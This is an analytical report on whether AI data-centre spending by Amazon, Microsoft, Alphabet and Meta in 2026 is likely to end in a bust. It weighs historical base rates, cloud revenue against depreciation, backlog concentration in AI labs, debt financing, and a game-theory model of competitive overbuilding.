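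The bank's estimate of timing is also fragile, because it depends on which event counts as the launch. Among past general-purpose information technologies, shares typically peaked relative to the market about 5.4 years after launch, then lost half of that lead by the tenth year. AI shares would peak in the spring of 2028 if the launch was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but they should have peaked around the time ChatGPT appeared if it was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

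### Companies that raise spending fastest

In *Surviving the AI Capex Boom* (2025), Kai Wu, founder of the investment firm Sparkline Capital, compared companies rather than technologies. Each month, he ranked American companies by how much their capital expenditure had grown over the previous year and divided them into five equal groups. He then compared the later share returns of the top and bottom groups, weighting every company equally. The data run from the end of 1995 to September 2025 and cover companies making up 99% of the market's value.

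The companies that had raised spending fastest did worse. This was true in all ten economic sectors and all three world regions Wu examined. The gap widened during the dot-com crash but also existed at other times. Returns fell fairly steadily from the most cautious group to the most aggressive.

Wu also reports a comparison over a longer period, with companies grouped by growth in total assets. Since 1963, the fastest-growing fifth has returned 8.4 percentage points a year less than the slowest-growing fifth. If the slow growers earned 12% a year, $100 invested in them would become about $311 after ten years, compared with $142 for the fast growers. The groups change every year, so these are returns from a trading rule, not from holding any particular company.

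SEI, another investment firm, used three measures of overinvestment (asset growth, unusually high capital expenditure and reliance on outside finance) and also found that it was followed by weaker returns. Both firms have a stake in the subject. Morningstar's article on the Sparkline study, *Why the AI Spending Spree Could Spell Trouble for Investors*, lists Sparkline's "Intangible Value" fund among the securities mentioned, and Wu advises investors to prefer companies that need less capital. But academics had documented the same pattern long before the AI boom.

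Across ten sectors, the companies that held back generally did better for their shareholders than the ones that spent the most. That would be surprising if companies that held back often lost badly to rivals, so this result bears more directly on the fear of falling behind than the counts of busts do.

There are three reasons to be cautious about this result. Companies that held back may have had less to fear. A low return can also mean that investors had paid too much for an ambitious company's shares, even if the spending itself was sensible. Finally, Wu gave every company equal weight, so the four hyperscalers barely affect the averages, and few of the other companies have older businesses as profitable as theirs.

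### Traits that AI shares with past busts

The table brings together the traits that these studies connect with busts, large bubbles or poor returns.

| Trait | Study | Does AI share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Investors can buy companies devoted to the technology | Warren and Gildea | Yes, although most of the largest builders also have other businesses |
| Outside money, much of it debt, pays for building | Warren and Gildea; SEI on outside finance | Yes |
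| Companies build ahead of paying customers | Warren and Gildea | Not so far |
| Share prices have risen steeply and are high relative to profits | Deutsche Bank | Yes |
| Capital expenditure is growing fast | Wu | Yes |
| The innovation is radical, well known and useful to other industries | Sorescu and colleagues | Yes |

The investor and writer Paul Kedrosky (2026) offers a different list in *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong*. He attributes most Western financial bubbles to one or more of four forces: government, technology, property and credit. He thinks AI is unusual in combining all four, and that perhaps only the railroads compare. But these categories are loose. Kedrosky assigns the fibre boom to property and technology alone, although the Telecommunications Act of 1996 helped to start it and telecom companies borrowed heavily. If government and credit are counted, fibre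 also had all four, and AI looks less exceptional.

A more basic problem with listing the traits of busts is that booms that ended well may have shared them. If nine in ten busts relied on outside money, and nine in ten other booms did too, then AI's reliance on outside money should not change anyone's estimate of how likely a bust is. This trait may be common in both groups, because large physical projects usually need more money than their builders have. Building ahead of customers is more likely to distinguish busts from other booms, because it is close to the definition of overbuilding.

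### How far to trust the base rate

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a group of comparable cases, here about 75%, and it depends first on which cases are included. Gildea's figure covers only technologies that had a boom and needed physical building, about a quarter of those in the study, so it is not the failure rate of new technologies in general. Sorescu and colleagues chose "major" innovations, and an innovation is usually called major because it succeeded. Leaving out failures would tend to make the returns to innovating companies look better than they were. Researchers also differ over what counts as major. *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles*, a 2014 draft by Sorescu and the same three colleagues, included only 16 innovations.

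The definition of a bust matters just as much. Imagine ten booms whose shares later fell by 10, 20, 35, 40, 45, 55, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. If a bust is a fall of at least 30%, eight of the booms ended in one, and the median fall among them was 57.5%. If a bust is a fall of at least 50%, five did, and the median was 70%. The stricter definition makes busts rarer and deeper. Deutsche Bank and Gildea selected their cases by different rules, so Deutsche Bank's 67% does not show that AI faces a worse fall than the typical bust in Gildea's sample, where the median was 58%.

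The cases are also not independent. Radio, aircraft and car shares all fell in the crash of 1929, and one event brought down internet retailers, fibre companies and equipment makers after 2000. A bust rate of 75% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way if it came from 200 independent booms, but about 13 points if those booms amounted to only 40 separate episodes. The studies also overlap, since any long list of technologies is likely to include railways and electricity, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears.

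Busts would still be common even if errors in selection or definition put the 75% figure off by a wide margin. Whether AI belongs in the same group as the other booms is a harder question.

### Booms that already had customers

Warren and Gildea write that in past busts companies built capacity before they had paying customers, and that AI companies so far have not. They estimate that revenue more than covers the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. If that difference matters, the 75% figure is too high for AI. The following hypothetical split of 200 booms illustrates by how much.

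| Group | Booms | Busts | Bust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built ahead of customers | 150 | 130 | 87% |
| Already had paying customers | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 200 | 150 | 75% |

With these numbers, comparing AI only with booms that had customers cuts the estimated risk from 75% to 40%. But if 35 of those 50 booms had gone bust, the estimate would be 70%, and restricting the comparison would hardly change it. The smaller group also makes the estimate less certain. Even if all 50 booms were independent, the margin of error around 40% would be about 14 points. Narrowing the group further, to booms with paying customers and heavy debt, would make the comparison closer but leave fewer cases.

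Which group a boom appears to belong in can also depend on when someone judges it. British railways and American telecom companies both had plenty of paying customers at first, so an early observer could have placed either boom in the safer group, before companies built the capacity that caused the trouble.

A fair comparison would therefore include whether customers existed for the capacity under construction as well as the capacity in use. For AI, demand is clearer for the capacity in use. Revenue must keep growing quickly to cover the data centres that companies have already committed to build, so the lower estimate is best treated as provisional.

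### Falling shares and continued building

All of these studies measure share prices or returns, but construction can continue after shares fall, as it did on the British railways. Companies that depend on new money, however, can stop building quickly. If a company worth $200 billion needs to raise $10 billion by selling shares, it must sell new shares worth 5% of its existing value. After a 58% fall in its share price, the same $10 billion amounts to 12%, and existing shareholders may refuse. A crash would therefore do more harm to an AI lab that relies on investors than to a hyperscaler that can pay for much of its building with profits from its older businesses.

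Who bears the losses also affects how much money remains available. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* contrasts the dot-com crash, which spread losses over many individual investors, with the British railway bust of the 1860s, which left banks with bad loans. The banks then lent less, and the downturn deepened. The article compares AI in 2025 with ten historical bubbles on measures such as what started the boom, how much companies invested and how long the assets would last. In its "rough-and-ready" ranking of how much damage a crash could do, a potential AI bubble comes behind only the three great railway busts of the 19th century. The ranking does not estimate how likely a crash is.

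The technologies themselves mostly survived. The Economist points out that Americans lost a lot of money on electric-light companies in the late 1800s but kept buying electric light. The economist Randall Morck argues that manias may benefit a whole economy, even though many investors lose, because they push money into innovation that would otherwise receive too little. Overall market returns are consistent with this. Ninety One's *Capital market assumptions April 2026* (2026) finds that total returns on American shares over a full technological transition were close to their long-run average. An investor who holds the whole market owns companies that use a new technology as well as those that build it, and the users benefit when overbuilding makes capacity cheap.

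Deutsche Bank's analysts found that past shakeouts usually began with something outside the industry, such as a recession or a credit shortage. They expected neither soon. They also saw almost none of the bankruptcies, forced mergers and nationalisations that had accompanied shakeouts in more mature industries. If outside shocks usually start the decline, healthy AI sales offer only partial protection, because a recession could shrink customers' budgets and make lenders more cautious at the same time.

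## The large cloud companies: how much of the spending customers cover

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet took in about $110 billion from cloud services, 56% more than a year earlier. AI customers probably already pay enough to cover the yearly cost of the data centres now running, but they do not yet pay enough to cover those on order. Two AI labs account for a large part of what customers have promised to spend in later years.

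### The third-quarter accounts

The table combines capital expenditure and spending plans from Fitzgerald with free cash flow from 王. AWS is Amazon's cloud business and Azure is Microsoft's.

| Company | Capital expenditure | Plan for all of 2026 | Cloud revenue | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion | AWS: $46.0 billion, up 39% | −$33.5 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | Azure: $33.2 billion, up 48% | $18.6 billion |
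| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | Google Cloud: $30.7 billion, up 103% | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | None reported | −$2.1 billion |

The growth rates for AWS and Azure match those in Amazon (2026) and Microsoft's earnings release, *FY27 Q1*. Amazon's headline free cash flow, an outflow of $42.4 billion, looks different because it covers twelve months. Most of the outflow came in the third quarter.

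The capital expenditure figures for Amazon and Microsoft include finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Amazon's figure without them was $75.9 billion, according to 鲍奕龙's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026), and Microsoft paid $39.4 billion in cash, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026).

Free cash flow in a single quarter can reflect things other than AI. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up a stock of its own AI chips to sell to other companies. Microsoft was the only one of the four with money left over, partly because suppliers delivered capacity late. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company had forecast capital expenditure of more than $50 billion. But Microsoft would still have had more than $13 billion left if it had spent another $5 billion.

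Meta's revenue rose 26%, but its operating profit fell 37%, mainly because of $9.9 billion in legal costs rather than AI. Without those legal costs, its operating profit would have risen by about 11%.

### What new capacity has to earn

Suppose a cloud company spends $100 billion on new capacity: $60 billion on chips and related equipment, and $40 billion on buildings and power supply. The buildings last twenty years. The company must earn 8% on its capital, and it pays $10 billion a year for electricity, staff and maintenance. The revenue it needs in the first year depends heavily on how long the chips last.

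| Yearly cost | Chips last five years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $12 billion | $20 billion |
| Buildings and power supply | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Return on capital | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Running costs | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Revenue needed | $32 billion | $40 billion |

The split between chips and buildings is realistic. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that an AI data centre drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, with computing equipment making up about two-thirds. Similarly, Alphabet spent about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure on servers and networking equipment. At $41 billion per gigawatt, $100 billion would buy about 2.4 gigawatts of capacity. One gigawatt is roughly what 850,000 average American households use.

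The same ratios give a rough test of this year's spending. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet plan to spend about $590 billion in 2026. To cover that, they would need about $190 billion a year in additional revenue if the chips last five years, or $235 billion if they last three. If each cloud business repeated the past year's growth, their combined revenue would rise by about $260 billion a year, which would be enough in both cases.

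Google Cloud would supply almost half of that increase, and part of its recent growth came from selling chips rather than renting out computing. If Google Cloud's growth rate halved, the combined increase would be about $200 billion, which would be enough if chips last five years but not if they last three. The test is crude because cloud revenue includes older services with their own costs, and some of the spending goes on Google's search engine, Amazon's robots and other things that cloud customers do not use.

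### The dispute over depreciation

Alphabet spreads the cost of its servers over six years. Storm, an economist who predicts that the AI investment bubble will burst, warns that specialised chips and servers may be economically obsolete within two or three years. If chips lasted two years instead of six, the capacity in the example would need $50 billion in first-year revenue instead of $30 billion.

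The dispute is partly about accounting. Assuming a longer life for chips moves their cost into later years without saving the company any cash. If a company spreads the cost of $60 billion of chips over six years but they stop earning money after three, it will have reported $10 billion a year in costs and must write off the remaining $30 billion.

It matters more how long customers will pay enough for an old chip to cover its electricity and upkeep. That depends on the supply of computing as well as on how good the newer chips are. When computing is scarce, customers who cannot get the newest chips rent older ones. In a glut, they can move to better equipment, and the oldest chips lose their customers first. Overbuilding would therefore shorten the useful life of chips that companies had already bought. A fall in demand would do the same and also reduce the companies' revenue.

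Spending also takes time to show up in reported profits. Rock & Turner's *Red Teaming The AI Investment Thesis* explains that companies do not start charging depreciation on chips until they put them to use, which can take six to eighteen months. In the third quarter, AWS kept 39% of its revenue as operating profit and Google Cloud kept 36%, but these strong results exclude depreciation on equipment that was not yet running.

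IEEE ComSoc's *AI Data Center Boom Carries Huge Default and Demand Risks* (2025) quotes the hedge-fund founder Harris Kupperman, who argued that data centres would lose value faster than they could generate revenue. Firstlinks published a calculation that companies would need $160 billion in revenue to cover $40 billion of depreciation, assuming they keep 25% of revenue after direct costs. At the time, AI revenue was running at $15–20 billion a year.

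AI revenue has since passed $160 billion a year, but depreciation has grown too. Exponential View, the research group that published Warren and Gildea's study, expected depreciation to approach $111 billion in 2026. Covering that at a 25% margin would take $444 billion in revenue. A 25% margin now looks too pessimistic for cloud companies, since AWS and Google Cloud keep more than 25% of their revenue even after depreciation, but it may still be realistic for companies that rent their computing.

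### Estimates that favour the revenue explanation

Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. This is more reassuring if they count all costs than if they count only depreciation. In the $100 billion example with five-year chips, $20 billion in revenue would cover 143% of the $14 billion depreciation but only 63% of the full $32 billion cost.

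Exponential View reported in June 2026 that quarterly AI revenue exceeded depreciation for the first time in the first quarter of the year. That comparison leaves out running costs and the return on capital, but the revenue estimate is useful because the researchers used records from more than 1,000 companies and removed double counting. If a user pays an AI lab $100 and the lab passes $60 of it to a cloud company, adding the two companies' sales gives $160, although the user paid only $100. After such corrections, annualised revenue outside China was about $175 billion, according to 李佳's *AI季度收入首超折旧成本，万亿美元算力豪赌步入回报验证期？* (2026), and revenue over the previous twelve months was about $110 billion.

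Morgan Stanley's estimates are more optimistic. Its analysts calculated the return on invested capital, which is yearly operating profit after tax divided by the money invested. 李佳's *科技巨头砸这么多钱，AI投资回报率到底行不行?* (2026) gives their results for three kinds of business.

| Business | Yearly revenue per gigawatt | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|
| Selling access to its own AI models, using its own data centres | $30.4 billion | 46% |
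| Renting out chips | $23 billion | 31% |
| Selling access to its own AI models, using rented data centres | $40.5 billion | 25% |

The 46% return comes from a profit of $17.9 billion per gigawatt, which implies an investment of about $39 billion. That is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion, so the high returns come from the revenue, not from an unusually low construction cost. At $23 billion per gigawatt, the $100 billion of capacity in the example would bring in about $56 billion a year, far more than the $32 billion it needs.

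Rental revenue could fall by about 43% and still cover the cost of that capacity, or by about 29% if the chips last three years. That margin is comfortable while computing is scarce. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply, and Amazon's Andy Jassy said customers were taking new chips almost as fast as the company installed them. But a glut could lower rental prices by that much. Long-distance bandwidth prices fell 63% in less than two years on the exchange Galbi followed.

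Lower prices might attract enough new use to offset the cuts. Exponential View reports that Google, OpenAI and others found that a 10% cut in the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, raised use by 12–18%. Revenue would then rise by only about 1–6%. Such cuts would not produce the growth the builders need unless customers also found new uses for AI.

Customers have also signed orders that the companies have not yet delivered. AWS reported a contracted backlog of $578 billion, Microsoft $677 billion and Alphabet $568 billion. Together that is about four years of the three companies' cloud revenue at the third-quarter pace, although Microsoft's figure also includes business software. A company with orders like these has good reason to build even if it doesn't fear its rivals.

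### The growth needed to cover data centres on order

Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue must grow 64% a year, to about 2.7 times its current level after two years, to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for that period. Revenue is now 143% of costs, so this implies that yearly costs would rise to almost four times today's level. The table shows what share of those costs revenue would cover after two years at different growth rates.

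| Revenue growth per year | Share of yearly cost covered |
|---|---|
| 40% | 73% |
| 56% | 90% |
| 64% | 100% |
| 100% | 149% |

AWS expects to grow by more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028, and the three cloud businesses together grew by 56% in the past year. Both rates are below 64%, but they include older services that have little to do with AI. Exponential View estimated that AI revenue alone was growing by about 200% a year. If that revenue tripled for one more year and then stopped growing, it would cover the data centres on order.

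The commitments therefore look ambitious rather than reckless, and a company could have made them on expected sales alone. Companies can still cancel some chip orders before delivery. But if AI growth slowed to 40% a year, which would be excellent in almost any other industry, more than a quarter of the cost would be uncovered.

*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $924.4 billion in purchase commitments, for chips, servers, electricity and video rights, and $130.5 billion in leases that have not yet started. Alphabet has promised suppliers about $1.60 for every dollar in its order backlog. Some of that spending will support search and advertising, which bring in revenue without any backlog, but Alphabet will have to pay for much of it even if cloud customers spend less than expected.

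### Who owes the backlog

OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion in signed computing contracts that the tracking site AIStockWire has counted (*OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI*, 2026). Their contracts with Amazon total $248 billion, or 43% of AWS's backlog. OpenAI's $250 billion contract with Microsoft equals 37% of Microsoft's backlog. The labs' actual shares of these backlogs are probably somewhat lower, because the contract values include optional amounts and Amazon and Microsoft have already delivered part of the work.

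OpenAI already accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the third quarter, about 11% of the total, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), which cites Microsoft's filing. The amount OpenAI owed Microsoft rose from $6 billion to $7.2 billion during the quarter. A single large order can also distort backlog growth. Microsoft's new commercial bookings fell 12% from a year earlier, when they had included a very large Azure contract.

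Some of the contracts are firmer than others. AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, although Anthropic can end some of them if the supplier seriously breaches the agreement. Nobody has disclosed the cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts. Even when a contract can't be canceled, the supplier can collect only what the customer is able to pay, and both labs have promised to pay far more than they currently earn.

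Investors reacted quickly to doubt about the revenue of one of these customers, OpenAI. On 8 October the *Financial Times* put OpenAI's annualised revenue at nearly $50 billion instead of $70 billion, a gap that came from accounting, not lost sales. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites CNBC figures showing that CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day, Oracle's 6% and Nvidia's 3%. Other news may have contributed, but the order of events suggests that investors know how much these suppliers depend on OpenAI.

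Some of the other large buyers are builders themselves. Microsoft and Meta rank third and fourth in AIStockWire's count, with $70.9 billion and $65.2 billion. Amazon also listed Meta among its new AWS customers. This resembles the telecom carriers that bought capacity from one another, though Microsoft and Meta can pay from profitable older businesses. Alphabet's backlog also includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture it partly owns.

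If an AI lab failed to pay while computing was scarce, a cloud company could rent the same chips to another customer. During a glut, it might not find one at a price that covered its costs. The backlog is therefore good evidence that customers want more computing now, but it gives less protection against a downturn in which AI labs lose their funding.

### The turn to debt

According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the four hyperscalers and Oracle together spent about $97 billion on capital projects in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025. He projects that they will spend more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

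The venture investor Tunguz reports that the large cloud companies issued an average of $20 billion in bonds a year from 2020 to 2024 and $96 billion in 2025, and he projects $159 billion for 2026. Morgan Stanley expects the four largest to need $238 billion in new debt of all kinds in 2026, but only $90 billion in 2028. The credit-rating firm S&P is more cautious and expects free operating cash flow at six companies, the four plus Oracle and SpaceX, to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

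Companies can also have others borrow for them. Meta has agreed to provide 20% of the $41 billion that two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas are likely to cost, according to Fitzgerald. Its partners will provide the other $33 billion or so, and Meta will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Meta avoids most of the upfront cost, and its promise to pay rent gives lenders confidence in the projects.

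Van Nieuwerburgh warns that such arrangements move risk without removing it, and some of that risk can return to the hyperscaler. Alphabet has guaranteed $98.5 billion for other companies' data centres and power equipment, so it may have to pay if the tenants do not.

The timing of the loans is another danger. According to Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025), owners of data centres under construction in late 2025 would need to refinance their loans in three to five years, when lenders might have less money available. An owner who cannot refinance can go bankrupt even if the building could earn rent for twenty years.

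Microsoft can still pay for its own construction, while some of its rivals are turning more to capital markets. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes this divide as widening. Borrowing gives lenders more power to stop construction, though it does not show why a company builds.

### Why forecasts for 2027 differ

Forecasts of AI spending in 2027 range from about $1 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion, largely because forecasters count different things. The highest is from the research firm TrendForce, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

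| Forecaster | Companies | Spending counted | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta | Capital expenditure that the companies report | $720–740 billion | About $1 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley | The same four | Data centres | $917 billion | $1.47 trillion |
| TrendForce | The same four, Oracle and four Chinese companies | Capital expenditure | $957 billion | More than $1.5 trillion |

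TrendForce's total is higher than Fitzgerald's partly because it covers five more companies. Morgan Stanley covers the same four companies as Fitzgerald, yet its 2026 figure for data centres alone is almost $200 billion more than the companies' total planned spending. That figure probably includes data centres that other firms pay for and the four companies lease. Morgan Stanley and TrendForce expect spending to rise about 60% in 2027, while Fitzgerald's figures imply a rise of nearly 40%.

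Morgan Stanley expects spending growth to slow to about 12% in 2028, taking the total to $1.64 trillion, because of shortages of chips, land, power and labour, and because companies will already have built ahead for demand up to 2029. A slowdown in 2028 would not necessarily mean that customers had lost interest.

The forecast's low figure for borrowing looks doubtful given its other figures. In 2028 the four companies would generate $1.23 trillion in operating cash, about $410 billion less than the spending on their data centres, but take on only $90 billion in new debt. Landlords, partners and the companies' savings could cover the remaining $320 billion or so. If landlords and partners cover most of it, much of the debt will still exist, but on other companies' balance sheets.

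### How investors reacted

Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on 29 October 2026, the day after the company reported results. The fall was the largest in one day since Alphabet went public and wiped out about $500 billion in market value. Google Cloud's revenue had just doubled, so weak demand for AI computing cannot explain the fall.

Slower growth in search revenue is a better explanation. Growth fell to 12%, from 17% in the second quarter and 19% in the first, and analysts had expected 15%, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Some investors feared that AI was taking business from Google's search engine. Search revenue also helps to pay for Alphabet's data centres, so slower growth leaves less money to build them. Net income fell 24%, but Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributes this largely to losses on Alphabet's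 investments in other companies.

Amazon's shares fell about 7% in after-hours trading, despite the fastest growth at AWS in nearly five years. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that investors were worried about its cash outflow and its main retail business. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after hours. It had positive free cash flow, spent less than analysts had expected and lowered its spending plan for the year. All three companies had strong cloud growth, so investors seem to have distinguished between them by how easily they could afford to keep building.

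The falls in share prices had not changed any company's plans by the end of October. On their earnings calls, Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet said it expected a significant increase. Investors had not yet fully reacted, so these statements cannot show whether lower share prices will restrain their spending.

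## Meta and its rivals: how fear of falling behind drives spending

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet can justify their data centre spending to investors by pointing to signed cloud contracts. Meta has justified its spending mainly by what AI does for its own apps and by products it hopes to sell later. If fear of falling behind drives spending at any of these four companies, it should be easiest to see at Meta.

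### What Meta is spending

Meta began 2026 planning capital expenditure of $115–135 billion for the year. By October it had raised the range to $135–145 billion, nearly twice what it spent in 2025. Meta (2026) attributed an early revision mainly to higher component prices, so some of the increase bought no extra capacity. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) puts spending through the third quarter at just over $85 billion. To reach the bottom of its range, Meta would have to spend about $50 billion in the fourth quarter, over 40% more than in the third.

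Meta's free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $0.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and was negative in the third. Its long-term debt rose from $58.7 billion, according to figures compiled in early 2026 for Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race*, to $83.7 billion by the end of June. Meta also cut about 8,000 jobs in May. It is now moving money from its loss-making virtual reality business into AI, according to Gerut's *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026).

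Partners pay some of the cost of Meta's data centres. *The gunslinger's dilemma* (Buntz, 2026) describes how Meta is building Hyperion, a huge data-centre campus in Louisiana, through a $27 billion joint venture whose debt is owed by a separate company, Beignet Investor LLC. In July Meta announced another venture, with the investment firm BlackRock, for a one-gigawatt data centre in El Paso, Texas.

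### What advertising returns

Meta's advertising revenue was $59.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 27% from a year earlier, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). The company showed 14% more ads and charged 12% more for each. It attributed the higher prices to better-performing ads, a stronger economy and exchange rates. New AI models raised clicks on Facebook ads by 8.3% and conversions (purchases and other actions advertisers want) by 15.7%. An early trial of language models on Instagram raised one type of conversion by only 1%.

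These are Meta's own measurements, but outside analysts also think AI has helped. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings*, which covers the third quarter of 2025, attributes most of a 10% rise in advertising prices to better performance. Meta also reports that its automated advertising tools handle sales worth $75 billion a year, but this figure is less useful because many of those advertisers would have bought advertisements anyway.

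The example in the previous section needed $32 billion of yearly revenue for each $100 billion of new capacity. At that rate, AI would have to add about $45 billion a year to Meta's revenue to cover its 2026 spending of about $140 billion. Meta's third-quarter revenue was $13.3 billion higher than a year earlier, an increase of $53 billion at an annual rate. That would be enough if AI caused nearly all of the increase. If revenue would have grown 10% without AI, AI's share would be about $33 billion, roughly a quarter less than needed. This test is rough because much of the equipment bought in 2026 is not yet running, and some of it will train models for products that have earned almost nothing so far.

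Meta's profit has grown much more slowly than its revenue. In the second quarter, total expenses rose 55%. Without legal charges and severance pay, operating profit would have risen 9%, while revenue rose 28%. Non-advertising sales from Meta's apps reached $1 billion for the first time, but that was less than 2% of the total. Muse, Meta's new AI agent, has 10 million users in the US and Canada. In October Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he planned to make Muse use computing ten times more efficiently within a year and hoped for large profits within several years, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026).

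### Selling spare computing

Meta's justification for building has recently widened. On 1 July 2026, Bloomberg reported that the company was setting up a business to sell spare computing capacity (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute*). Zuckerberg soon confirmed that Meta was exploring the idea. Later that month, Anthropic was in early talks to lease $10 billion of capacity (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute*).

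On the July earnings call, Zuckerberg said Meta was getting many offers for its computing capacity at "a significant premium over what we paid for it". But he expected Meta to earn higher margins by selling AI services that run on it, and thought it would be foolish to sell all the capacity for a short-term profit. Meta was also renting capacity from other companies, and it reported no cloud revenue in the third quarter. Meta still gives its own products as the main reason for building capacity.

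Meta can rent out capacity, which makes its spending less risky, but rents would fall in a glut, when Meta would need the income. Meta may also have based some of its spending since July on expected rental income, so it is a less clear test of whether fear drives spending than it was in 2025.

### The reasons executives have given

In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He added that Alphabet could find uses for the equipment even if it bought too much. The same week Zuckerberg said there was a meaningful chance that many companies were overbuilding, but he called their decisions rational because a company that fell behind would be "out of position" in the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. NBC DFW reported both remarks and a reply from David Cahn, the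 investor who had predicted an end to the chip shortage. Cahn said the remarks supported his view that game theory and fear of missing out, rather than revenue or use, were driving AI spending.

The same reasoning reappeared in 2025. In September, Zuckerberg agreed that an AI bubble was "definitely" possible, as Dubach notes. In October, he told analysts, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting," and Meta's shares fell sharply, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the choice as either overinvesting and losing money or underinvesting and losing revenue, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article by Asa Fitch, reposted in Low's *Big Tech Thinks AI Underspending Riskier Than Overspending. Investors Are Dubious* (2025).

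Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stressed the opposite danger in February 2026. He said that if he bought enough computing power for $1 trillion of revenue and earned only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. In July Zuckerberg called AI "a big bet across the industry" and gave another defensive reason for building it, that Meta should not rely on other companies' models. *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple's terms* (Wallace, 2026) connects this wish for independence to Meta's long dependence on Apple.

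In *Muse Wonder*, a podcast interview published in October 2026 (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Zuckerberg recalled that at the end of 2025 Meta was about to commit $100 billion or $200 billion, although "we haven't seen the models yet". He had asked Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, whether Wang was sure it would work. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Susan Li, the chief financial officer, had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

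These statements prove less than Cahn suggested. "Underinvesting" can mean losing sales as well as losing a race, and Altman mentioned revenue. Executives also choose their words to persuade investors. Zuckerberg's remarks are better evidence because they could embarrass him. They show that Meta committed the money without waiting for proof that its models would work, but a very optimistic company would have done that too. He also told the story just as Meta launched Muse Wonder, its first frontier model, when admitting earlier doubts was safer.

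None of these executives said how much less he would spend if his rivals stopped, and that difference is the part of the budget that fear explains. Cahn explored this question with a thought experiment in Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*. He argued that somebody who controlled the only AI company in the world, and was certain that AI would be as important as the internet, would still build slowly. They would wait for some revenue, learn how the cooling systems performed and adjust the next design. On this view, optimism would lead companies to build anyway, but competition makes them build faster, partly because a rival may take the available land, power and workers first. But the thought experiment is less convincing during a shortage, when even a company without rivals would lose sales by waiting.

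### A game with two companies

A simple game shows how two sensible companies can both make an investment they expect to lose money on. Suppose a data centre costs 100. If demand is strong, a company that builds alone earns 300, and if both build, each earns 150. A company that waits while its rival builds loses 200 of its existing business. If demand is weak, a data centre earns 20, and a company that waits loses nothing. If neither builds, nothing changes.

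When both build, each gains 50 if demand is strong and loses 80 if it is weak. If strong and weak demand are equally likely, each loses 15 on average. The table gives one company's expected result for each combination of choices.

| | Rival builds | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds | −15 | +60 |
| Company waits | −100 | 0 |

Building is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival builds, building loses 15 and waiting loses 100. If the rival waits, building earns 60 and waiting earns nothing. So both build and expect to lose 15 each, although they would break even if both waited. Campbell and Turner saw the same prisoner's dilemma in the British railways' rival lines.

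The result depends on p, the probability of strong demand. If the rival builds, building has an expected value of 50p − 80(1 − p), or 130p − 80, while waiting has an expected loss of 200p. Building is better when p is above 80/330, or about 24%. If the rival waits, building has an expected value of 280p − 80, which is positive when p is above 80/280, or about 29%. But when both build, each expects a profit only if p is above 80/130, or about 62%.

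| Probability of strong demand | What each company does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 24% | Waits | No gain or loss |
| 24–29% | Copies its rival | A loss if both build |
| 29–62% | Builds, whatever its rival does | A loss for both |
| Above 62% | Builds, whatever its rival does | A profit for both |

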